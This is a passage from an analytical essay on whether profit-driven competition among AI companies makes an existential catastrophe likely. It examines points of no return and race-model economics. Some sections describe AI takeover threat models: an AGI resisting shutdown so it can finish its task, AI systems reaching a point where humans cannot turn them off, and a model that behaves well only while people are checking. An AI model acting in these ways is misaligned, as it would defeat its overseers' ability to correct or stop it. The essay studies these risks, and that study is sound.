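# Does the pursuit of profit in AI threaten human existence, and is it too late to change course?

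## What the claim says and what would make it true

A small number of firms, known in the field as frontier companies, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Several Chinese firms are some months behind. Training and running these models requires enormous data centres. Alphabet can pay for these with profits from its advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and metered access to their models, but they also depend on investors, who expect a return.

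By December 2026, the models work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and write most of the code at the leading companies. The methods for making sure they pursue the goals their developers intend are still imperfect.

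Some researchers and critics argue that companies competing for profit will build AI that ends human life or permanently removes human control, and that the chance to prevent this has gone or soon will. Four premises have to hold for that to be true:

1. Profit pushes developers to take more risk than society would accept.
2. Some of the resulting harms would be existential and irreversible.
3. The time for preventing those harms has passed, or is about to.
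4. No institution can correct course before then.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Companies might take reckless risks whose worst results are terrible but recoverable, as banks did before 2008. The harms might be as bad as the critics fear but many decades away. The deadline might be close, but governments might meet it. So evidence that AI companies cut corners supports the first premise but not the other three.

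### A strong version and a weak one

In *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody asserts all four. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means a machine that can reason at human level in every domain. A. Nobody argues that reckless companies beat careful ones because markets reward speed and safeguards reduce performance. An AGI with any long-term task, the argument continues, will work out that it cannot finish the task if people switch it off, and will act to stay on. In this account, no one can stop the race to build AGI, because governments would continue in secret and companies would find ways around the rules. A. Nobody concludes: "There is no realistic way to stop AGI development before it surpasses human control." A revised version, *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, is the opening chapter of the book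 *Driven to Extinction* and repeats that "no regulatory framework will stop it".

The case against profit in particular is weaker than the titles suggest. The book chapter blames rivalry between states as well as capitalism, and says this rivalry would drive AGI forward even if companies' incentives were fixed. If that is right, taking the profit out of AI would not remove the danger. The fourth premise is also a political forecast here, with fairly little support. A. Nobody calls a worldwide moratorium the only real solution but rates it highly unlikely, since every country will suspect the others of cheating. That is a real obstacle, but inspection regimes exist to address such suspicion. The essay adds that anyone with enough computing power could build AGI in a basement. The book weakens this point by conceding that development is extremely resource-intensive today, though it predicts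 that this will change. While development still needs so many resources, regulators know where to look for it.

Geoffrey Hinton's claim is much weaker. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In October 2024 he said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits" (Fortune, 2024). At the Nobel banquet that December, he extended the point to the industry, saying that if companies chasing short-term profits create beings more intelligent than people, "our safety will not be the top priority" (Hinton, 2024, *Banquet speech*). Later that month he told BBC radio that the profit motive alone is "not going to be sufficient" to make companies build AI safely (Common Dreams, *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict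 Regulations*).

That last statement depends only on premise 1. It would be true even if the worst disaster AI could cause were one from which everyone recovered within ten years. Hinton believes the danger is existential and has given a numerical estimate of it, but he argues for that separately and less confidently. In the banquet speech he said that we have no idea whether we can stay in control. He disagrees with A. Nobody about premise 4. In the BBC interview he said that only government regulation can force the big companies to do more safety research, which makes sense only if regulation can work.

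Hinton's testimony on premise 1 deserves some weight because he knows the technology and worked for years inside one of the companies. But his remark about Altman is a judgement of one man's character, and in the speech he referred to "evidence" about profit-driven companies without describing it. He also doesn't think that profit explains everything. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, reports an interview, first published in August 2025, in which Hinton said that short-term profits drive the research for the owners, while the researchers mostly follow their curiosity about the problem in front of them.

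A better argument for premise 1 requires no judgment of anyone's character. Bostrom (2002) pointed out in *Existential Risks* that reducing existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from a safer model, but the company that pays for the safety captures only a small share of the benefit, so a market may supply too little of it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. The shortfall in safety could be worse in a race, where each developer gains by moving before the others even if all would prefer to go slower.

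We can't determine the size of the shortfall from theory alone. Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows AI forecasting closely, offered rough personal guesses in *My AI Opinions* (2026), with repeated caveats that he could be wrong. If companies did only as much safety work as normal corporate incentives encourage, he would put the chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity would want to do so at 50%. At the companies' current level of effort, he puts it at 20%. He thinks that the profit motive alone would be very dangerous, but that companies now do more safety work than it would lead them to do.

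### What counts as existential, and as irreversible

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An "endurable" disaster may cause enormous destruction, but people can recover from it or find ways to cope. A "terminal" one kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it happened, it would end all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" reduce what that life could become. By this definition, a world war fought with conventional weapons is not existential, and neither is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Bostrom added that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable.

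Another philosopher, Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (quoted by researchers at Convergence Analysis). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives in a terrible and permanent form. Taken together, these definitions make an existential catastrophe either human extinction or a loss of humanity's prospects so severe that recovery is impossible. Premise 2 can therefore be true even if AI never kills anyone, because a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count.

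Philosophers disagree about how to define an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether to define it ex post, by how things actually turn out, or ex ante, by a collapse in what people could reasonably expect at the time. On an ex ante definition, the catastrophe could occur when humanity's prospects collapse, even if daily life continues as before and the visible disaster is still years away.

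Bostrom's view of risk has a similar consequence, since he judges a risk by what people knew at the time. He counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although we now know that this was physically impossible. By the same reasoning, a company can take an unacceptable gamble with AI even if no harm follows. The lack of a catastrophe so far is thus poor evidence that the gambles were acceptable.

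"Irreversible" also needs a definition. In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2010) noted that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, so the word alone doesn't distinguish one harm from another. He offered two better ways to understand it. One is based on option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The other is based on the idea that some losses are unique and nothing else makes up for them. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, later described a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever can be done is not enough.

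For AI, it is useful to define an irreversible harm as one that no available actor could undo within a stated time using realistic resources. Unless the actor, time and resources are specified, two people can disagree about whether a harm is reversible and both be right. Irreversible harm is also a much broader category than existential harm, since it includes even a single death. Evidence that AI products have already permanently harmed some people, however serious, therefore does not establish premise 2.

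### The point of no return

The last chance to prevent a catastrophe can come long before the catastrophe itself. In October 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people planning their careers around AI should care less about when an AI might seize power than about the point of no return, the day on which those trying to reduce the risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. He quotes Ord making the same point about climate change, where the effects arrive long after the last chance to avert them. More generally, a point of no return is the time after which a named group can no longer do much to prevent an outcome.

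In the first of Kokotajlo's three examples, a superhuman AGI is still confined to a laboratory. Nobody knows how to align it, meaning how to make its goals match what people want, and other developers will soon have their own version. There isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will release theirs, and only another unaligned AGI could oppose it. The released system might take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to stop it.

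In the second example, the AI systems are weak and narrow rather than superhuman, but they have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. People could in principle slow the improvement or keep AI out of positions of power, but AI is making so much money that the political opposition to either step is too strong. Those who worry about the risk wish they had done more research earlier or built a political movement when there was less resistance.

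In the third scenario, AI is good at little except persuasion, and persuasion tools have wrecked public debate. Society has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, because factions with more money and data hold their attention. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people worried about AI falls apart or gets worse at seeking the truth.

The second example is the only one in which the obstacle is the money being made. Premise 1 is about profit making developers careless, but in Kokotajlo's example profit creates a constituency that blocks the remedy, which could happen even if every developer were careful by its own standards. The first example depends on a race, which governments could run without any companies. So the essay gives more support to the idea that a deadline may pass unnoticed than to the idea that commerce will be the reason.

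One reader, commenting under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, objected that a takeover would be a fact about the world, whereas a point of no return depends on who is acting and with what means. The reader gave the example of catching a falling ball in a net. Suppose the ball weighs one kilogram and starts from rest. After *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t*, so a net that can absorb momentum up to *p* must catch it within *p*/9.8 seconds. If *p* is 49, that allows five seconds, and a net twice as strong allows ten. Without knowing the net's strength, nobody can say when it becomes too late. The reader also doubted that real-world influence disappears all at once. On the reader's view, a pessimist should think that most of the chance was lost long ago, some of it when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything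 and work on the problem.

Kokotajlo largely agreed. He replied that the essay had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", meaning some group with some influence to lose, and had allowed that the group might lose it over years. Even if most of the chance has already gone, he measures the loss against the influence that the group has now. The point of no return comes when most of that remaining influence is gone, so by definition it cannot be in the past. This seems a fair reply, but it means that people who say it is already too late cannot be using Kokotajlo's definition. They must be measuring against what somebody could once have done.

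Five years later Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture according to his biography on the podcast Clearer Thinking, distinguished two points of no return. In *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025), the hard point is the moment when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point is the moment when people could still turn the systems off but will not want to, because the economy, the armed forces, diplomacy or even their love lives depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and is about as hard to come back from as the hard one. Profit bears most directly on the soft point, because many people will defend a system that earns a great deal of money.

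A commenter questioned whether the soft point is really a point of no return, since political will is absent now but may appear later and vanish again. The commenter could imagine China's leader deciding that superintelligence had to be stopped, or voters bringing an anti-AI party to power after mass unemployment, though elections every four years might be too slow. Alfour conceded that he had explained himself badly. He meant a state in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern is left, not just a current lack of will to regulate AI. That answers the objection, but it also makes the claim harder to prove. One would have to show that the people and bodies who might change their minds have lost the power to act if they did. Weak regulation today, or a parliament voting down a bill, is not evidence that the soft point has passed.

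### Three ways to read "too late"

The phrase can mean that the point has already passed. Alfour believes something like this about countries acting alone. He writes that a single G20 country could conceivably have made banning superintelligence a priority in the past, but he finds that close to inconceivable now. The commenter disagreed. Even if Alfour is right, several countries acting together might still manage a ban. The point would have passed for everybody only if no combination of governments, courts, companies and voters could still have much effect. On that reading, premise 4 follows from premise 3, and both are false if even one way of changing course still works.

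"Too late" can mean that the point of no return is approaching. Premises 3 and 4 are then separate claims again, and the question is whether the technology moves faster than the institutions. *My AI Opinions* offers a definition that suits this reading. It places the point of no return at the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do so at once or because it controlled too much of the economy or the government. Alexander's "humans" are a far larger group than Kokotajlo's risk reducers, so his point should come later. Two people may therefore use the same phrase for dates that are years apart without disagreeing.

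Or each harm may have its own point of no return. In a later note to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo distinguishes points of no return caused by AI from those caused by nuclear war or pandemics. We can also distinguish among the harms from AI. It may be too late to keep criminals from getting a certain AI capability but not too late to prevent a permanent dictatorship. This is the most useful of the three readings because anyone who says "too late" must then say for what and for whom.

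### Which evidence bears on which premise

The most direct evidence for premise 1 is what companies did when safety cost them money. Models of races can show that companies have an incentive to sacrifice safety, but their conduct shows whether they act on it. The relevant comparison is with developers who don't seek profit, such as governments, because profit doesn't cause a risk that every developer would take.

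Premise 2 can't have evidence of that kind. Bostrom observed that trial and error does not work for existential risks, since nobody gets to learn from the error. We can only have evidence about the premise's parts: whether people can recall a model after its release, whether they can shut down a system that resists, and whether those who gain power through AI could hold it indefinitely. Incidents from which everyone recovered are relevant only if they reveal a mechanism that would still operate at a larger scale.

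Premise 3 depends on facts such as how fast AI systems are improving, how quickly people are coming to depend on them, and whether the most capable models still need a few large, visible data centres. Premise 4 is that no institution can act in time, so it depends on the record of laws, courts, markets and agreements between companies. One clear case of an institution changing what a frontier company did, by enough to matter, would count heavily against it. Even a long list of failures would make the premise more likely but would not prove it.

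Multiplying separate estimates of the four premises doesn't work either. Alexander tried this with his own numbers. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. A simple calculation would then cut his 20% estimate of doom to 12%, but he left it at about 20%. He reasoned that a pause is more likely in worlds that were going to be safer anyway, with slower progress and more warnings, and that a pause mostly delays the danger.

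## Testing whether competition for profit makes companies take too much risk

Suppose only one company is building advanced AI. The company is worth 1 trillion dollars. It can release a new model that has a 90% chance of adding 200 billion dollars to its value and a 10% chance of doing 10 trillion dollars of damage to other people. On average, the release adds 180 billion dollars to the company's value and does 1 trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who received the gain and also suffered the damage would not release the model.

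A company that cares only about its own value will release it. Even if courts award the victims everything the company owns, it can lose only the 1 trillion dollars it is worth, which is a tenth of the damage. A 10% chance of losing 1 trillion dollars costs it 100 billion on average, less than the 180 billion it expects to gain. The victims can't collect the rest from the shareholders, because the law limits a shareholder's loss to the value of the shares. Under this rule, called limited liability, once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, it has no financial reason to take more care to avoid an even worse disaster. If the damage were 1,000 trillion dollars instead of 10 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be 100 billion.

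Often nobody makes the company pay even that first tenth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, and the product's price doesn't reflect it. The public-good argument for premise 1 relies on this externality, which arises even without competition.

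The threat of lawsuits can't deter a company from causing extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. But extinction would also destroy the company, so even a selfish company has some reason to avoid it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a company with no competitors. The company keeps developing until the hazard rate, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, reaches the rate at which more development raises its profits. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 2% and carries a 1% risk of ending them, the company continues. It stops when the risk reaches 2%. This rule leaves out the value of everyone else's lives. Real managers presumably don't want to die, so they might stop sooner than the rule implies.

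### Adding rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) introduced the model that later work on AI races starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster.

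A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When teams don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when the safety level is *μ*/(*en*), where *μ* is the range over which capability varies and *e* is the teams' enmity. (If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.) If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams keep a safety level of a half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to a half, two teams take full precautions,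 but with five teams the chance of disaster is still 60%.

More surprisingly, knowing more about capability can raise the risk. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, so that capability matters more and corner-cutting less, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability. The chance rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, whereas a team that knows nobody's capability has nothing to react to. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, telling teams everyone's capability can be safer than telling each team only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals.

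This model does not include money. Enmity could represent the market share a company expects to lose or one government's fear of another. The model therefore supports the claim that rivalry makes developers take risks, but profit has no special role in it.

There is a little evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind took more risks. But the risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everybody.

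### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

One might expect that if the catastrophe were bad enough, even bitter rivals would hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, argues that they would not. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The player who deploys first, the leader, pays an investment *I*. If the AGI is safe, which has probability *π*, the leader collects a prize *V*, less a share *S* that goes to the follower. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

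Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safety is 0.5, the follower gets nothing and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The leader expects half the prize, minus 50 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for the investment. The follower expects to lose 50 without doing anything. Because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both roles, it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever half the prize is more than 10, so the race begins once the prize exceeds 20.

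Compare that with a world in which nobody deploys. Leading is better than that only if half the prize exceeds 60, which requires a prize above 120. Between 20 and 120, a player will deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. At a prize of 60, for example, the leader expects to lose 30, but it would lose 50 by letting the rival go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". The threshold for racing is *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which does not contain *D*, so doubling the cost of the catastrophe makes the region larger:

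| Prize above which... | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| a player prefers leading to following | 20 | 20 |
| deployment is worth the risk to the leader | 120 | 220 |
| deployment is worth the risk to both players together | 220 | 420 |

The last row shows what Tan calls the social planner's threshold. It is probably too low for AI companies, because the planner adds up only the two players' losses. If the players are companies, that leaves out nearly all of humanity.

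A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to keep the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive striking becomes. The AGI race is unusual because a player who holds back still faces the same catastrophe, caused by the rival instead.

A player has more reason to race if it believes it is the safer of the two. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 0.5 chance of being safe and the rival's only 0.45. Going first then seems to reduce the danger, and if the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, is 100, the racing threshold falls from 20 to 10. If *D* is 200, the threshold falls to zero, so the player would deploy for no prize, just to keep the rival from doing it. *D* no longer cancels out, but a larger *D* makes such a player hurry when it should make it more cautious. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned like this. Two rivals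 can each believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

One of Tan's two proposed remedies is to share the prize, perhaps through a "windfall clause" that redistributes the profits from AGI. When *D* is 100, giving the follower about 45% of the prize raises the racing threshold to the planner's 220, while a 30% share raises it only to 50.

The other remedy is a penalty that only the leader pays, which can't cancel out because it appears on just one side of the comparison. To raise the threshold to 220, the penalty has to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, or 200 here. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice its loss from global ruin. A smaller penalty would still help, since a penalty of 100 would raise the threshold from 20 to 120.

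Since nobody could collect after an extinction, the company would have to hand over the money beforehand and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. This differs slightly from the equation, in which the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the chance of safety is 0.5, losing 100 for certain would deter as much as a 50% chance of losing 200. The deposit would still be more than a company could pay if *D* is the cost of global ruin, but for large disasters that people would survive, the scheme may be more affordable than Tan suggests.

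Tan also infers from the cancellation that a smaller AI disaster, perhaps one that cuts the power to hospitals, would not by itself slow developers down, although many people expect it to. The accident might convince both players that *D* is 200 and not 100, but the race starts at a prize of 20 either way. If each player thinks it is the safer one, the shock would speed them up. On this view, an accident slows the race only if it leads governments to impose penalties or divide the prize.

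### When holding back makes everyone safer

*D* cancels only if the rival would deploy just as soon and just as unsafely as the player who holds back would have. This strong assumption fits badly with the rest of Tan's model, in which AGI becomes safer the longer people spend on safety research. If the rival isn't ready to deploy, holding back allows more time for that research.

Tan does not work out the case where holding back raises the chance of safety from 0.5 to 0.6. With *D* at 100, the follower would then expect to lose 40 instead of 50, so leading is better only if half the prize exceeds 20. The racing threshold is therefore 40, and it rises to 60 with *D* at 200. This is the equation for the player who thinks itself safer, with the sign reversed. A larger *D* again discourages racing, so an accident that made people more afraid would slow the race a little. Under the paper's formula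 for safety learning, going from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about a third more research time, so a rival being a year behind after three years of work would be enough.

The improvement is limited, because the threshold of 40 is still far below 120, where the leader breaks even. The threshold would rise only to 120 even if holding back made the AGI certain to be safe. The remaining gap between 120 and 220 comes from the externality, which a lone company would also create. So the cancellation doesn't hold in every race, but removing it doesn't make selfish players safe.

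Whether a rival would also hold back depends on what the firms can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as research and institutions improve, and firms that develop past it risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by leaving on its own. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or keep to a safer pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. This supports the view that companies can restrain one another, since the firms in the model care only about their own profits.

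Such firms can regard a large risk as low. Suppose that racing at full speed would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and that the safe pace is half of full speed. By the paper's formulas, both firms then do better if they both race than if they both keep to the safe pace, unless the hazard exceeds 5% a year. At 4% a year, they would race even if they trusted each other completely. Everyone else would then face about a one in three chance of a deadly disaster within ten years.

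Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually raises the danger, but the teams in their model see how strong the others are and then choose only once, so they can't slow down in response to a rival that slows down. Companies decide month by month, so the later model is more realistic on this point.

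In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival has to learn that it has stopped. If the news arrives immediately, two rivals always go at least as far as a lone company would, but in several versions of the model they don't go much further. If the news arrives slowly enough, the firms may race until disaster is certain. They may also do so if neither has much trust that the other is rational, however good the monitoring is. The paper opens with a public exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked about a pause if every competitor joined and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, the problem is a lack of trust and monitoring, which treaties can address much more easily than a desire to race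 whatever the others do.

Models of rival states raise the same question. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, models two players who can cooperate or defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. According to Tan, cooperation becomes stable in the RAND model once the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the disagreement between this model and Tan's own to timing, since the RAND players choose before the race begins and Tan's are already in it. But timing doesn't explain much, because players can still slow down mid-race, and if slowing down lowers the risk, the harm from a catastrophe again affects their choice. *Equilibrium Strategies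 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, likewise suggests that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

The most detailed case for restraint comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to observe a moratorium. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure that the paper bases loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on four things:

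- how far one state is ahead
- how much the winner gains over the loser
- how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely
- how uncertain the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

If both states fear a loss of control enough, each pauses whatever the other does. Both race if they fear it too little, and this is most likely when neither is ahead. Between these extremes, in some cases each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In others, the leader wants to pause, but the state behind keeps going because it sees a chance to catch up. A smaller prize for winning makes a stable pause easier, as in Tan's model.

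Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people are more worried about AI, citing open letters and opinion polls. This is the weakest part of the paper. A government will support a moratorium only if it fears losing control more than it fears losing to a rival, and a poll of citizens doesn't measure either fear. Roussel and colleagues themselves describe the room for a moratorium as limited at present. Their model does show that self-interest alone doesn't force states to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, also disputes the assumption that it does.

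### How much of the danger comes from the prize

A company in a race ignores part of the harm it might do, and it also wants to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of each separately. In Gan's model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They start with an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. The racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%.

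The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are not forecasts, and Gan says they illustrate the model.

To explain why the companies go so fast, Gan calculates for each regime how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, which is just the cost of waiting a month for the money. A racing company requires another 0.5% because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, and a further 7.5% because waiting lowers its odds of winning the prize. It refuses an extra month of delay that would reduce the total hazard by less than about 8.3%.

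If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed gave no advantage, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which attributes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest. If instead each company had to count all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on which force one removes first, because the two multiply each other. The average of the two estimates is about 65%, or 44% if the original risk is 25% rather than 75%. Gan also admits that the contest's large share of the 8.3% follows mostly from setting the strength of the contest so that companies put half their computing power into research.

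The common rule matters most for premise 1 because it maximises the companies' joint payoff, so a single owner of all three would choose the same slow pace out of self-interest. In this model, a profit-seeking company without rivals is fairly cautious, and rivalry causes most of the danger. But this result depends on companies losing little by waiting. Gan sets that loss at 3% a year and leaves out the revenue that better models would bring in along the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, better models raise profits as soon as the firm has them, and even firms that trust each other will accept a high risk to get them. Impatient investors make even a company without rivals more dangerous. The rest of the world would also not choose the 6% chance of catastrophe that suits the owners.

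In the same calculation, adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two companies to 81% with four. Companies use some of the added safety from extra safety work to go faster, so if every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing would fall only from 75% to about 54%. One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. If every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. Real companies release their work late or keep it secret, so this is more of a thought experiment than a policy.

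### Whether developers would race without profit

These models don't require the players to have shareholders. Tan describes the two players as "sovereign agents" and has the United States and China in mind. The American government had no investors to please when it gambled on the first atomic bomb test. A non-profit developer can also believe that it is safer than everyone else. If it cares only about preventing a catastrophe, that belief could lead it to deploy first.

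States may race even harder than companies. Tan assumes that the follower gets nothing, on the grounds that the first to build AGI would dominate its rival militarily as well as economically. Companies that lose usually still get something, because customers can switch to whichever model comes out next. When the follower got 30%, the racing threshold was 50 instead of 20. Someone who thinks AGI brings military domination should therefore worry more about governments than companies.

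Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence doesn't make sense even for states. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first, then a race could provoke a war between great powers, end in a loss of control over the AI, or undermine liberal democracy at home. Governments may see it differently, but Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the others would too.

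It is also unclear whether the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that many American officials talk as though they were. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. But the paper finds little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two were racing. The paper quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

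Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying behind that story comes from the technology industry. If they are right, profit and national rivalry are connected causes, because companies that want fewer rules have a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat, and a government that believes them will regulate less. The evidence has a gap, since outsiders would struggle to tell a secret Chinese programme from no programme. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

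How much blame profit deserves therefore depends largely on whether China is racing. If it isn't, the competition that matters today is mostly between American companies, and removing the chance of profit would remove much of the pressure to race. If it is, A. Nobody is right that rivalry between states would keep the race going without the profit motive. Either way, profit doesn't explain the wish to come first, since any serious rivalry produces it. But the pursuit of profit does add owners whose losses are capped, investors who dislike waiting, and an industry with money to spend on keeping regulation away.

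### Harms for which markets reward safety

Competition can also make AI safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several others that build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. This is probably because a safer product takes customers from rivals, which benefits the company but not the industry as a whole. But the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. This matters for premise 1 because the frontier companies are the suppliers.

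Tsoy studies harms such as toxic output, malicious use and misinformation. Customers punish failures effectively when they suffer the harm themselves and can tell who was at fault. For example, a bank whose AI agent deletes its records will switch suppliers. But customers don't punish a company when they want the harmful product, as with the intimate images, or when the harm falls on strangers.

Courts can help in some of those cases. They can make a company worth $1 trillion pay in full for $1 billion of damage to people who never bought its products, if those people can prove that it was responsible. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the damage. But it can't pay more than it is worth, so the incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's value. Insurance can do a bit better, because an insurer charges for the risk in advance, while the company still has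 money. But insurers have limited funds too, and a disaster that struck all their customers at once could bankrupt them.

None of these can punish a company after an extinction. They might still reduce the risk of one indirectly, if the faults that customers and courts punish have the same cause as the faults that could kill everyone. Tan makes this argument about liability, reasoning that misaligned AI would cause both survivable and existential disasters. The hope is reasonable, since a company that fixes an agent's tendency to ignore instructions may well make its later models less dangerous. But customers can only punish the failures they notice, so a model that behaved well only while people were checking would sell just as well as a safe one.

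## Checking what companies did when safety cost them money

The race models show that companies have reasons to cut corners on safety. Whether they do so can be checked against the record, but both critics and defenders of the industry can easily find an anecdote that suits them. A fairer test counts a case only if the company itself made the decision at a known time, safety really did conflict with money or speed, and outsiders know what the company chose.

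This check leaves out most of what companies say about safety, because a pledge costs nothing until a company has to keep it. It also leaves out government orders and accidents, though not how companies respond to accidents. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, points out that people outside the company could hardly tell this apart from a pause Anthropic had chosen.

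The rule doesn't remove all the bias. A company has every reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, but it will keep quiet about skipping a week of testing to beat a rival. The public record therefore probably makes the companies look more careful than they are.

### The money at stake

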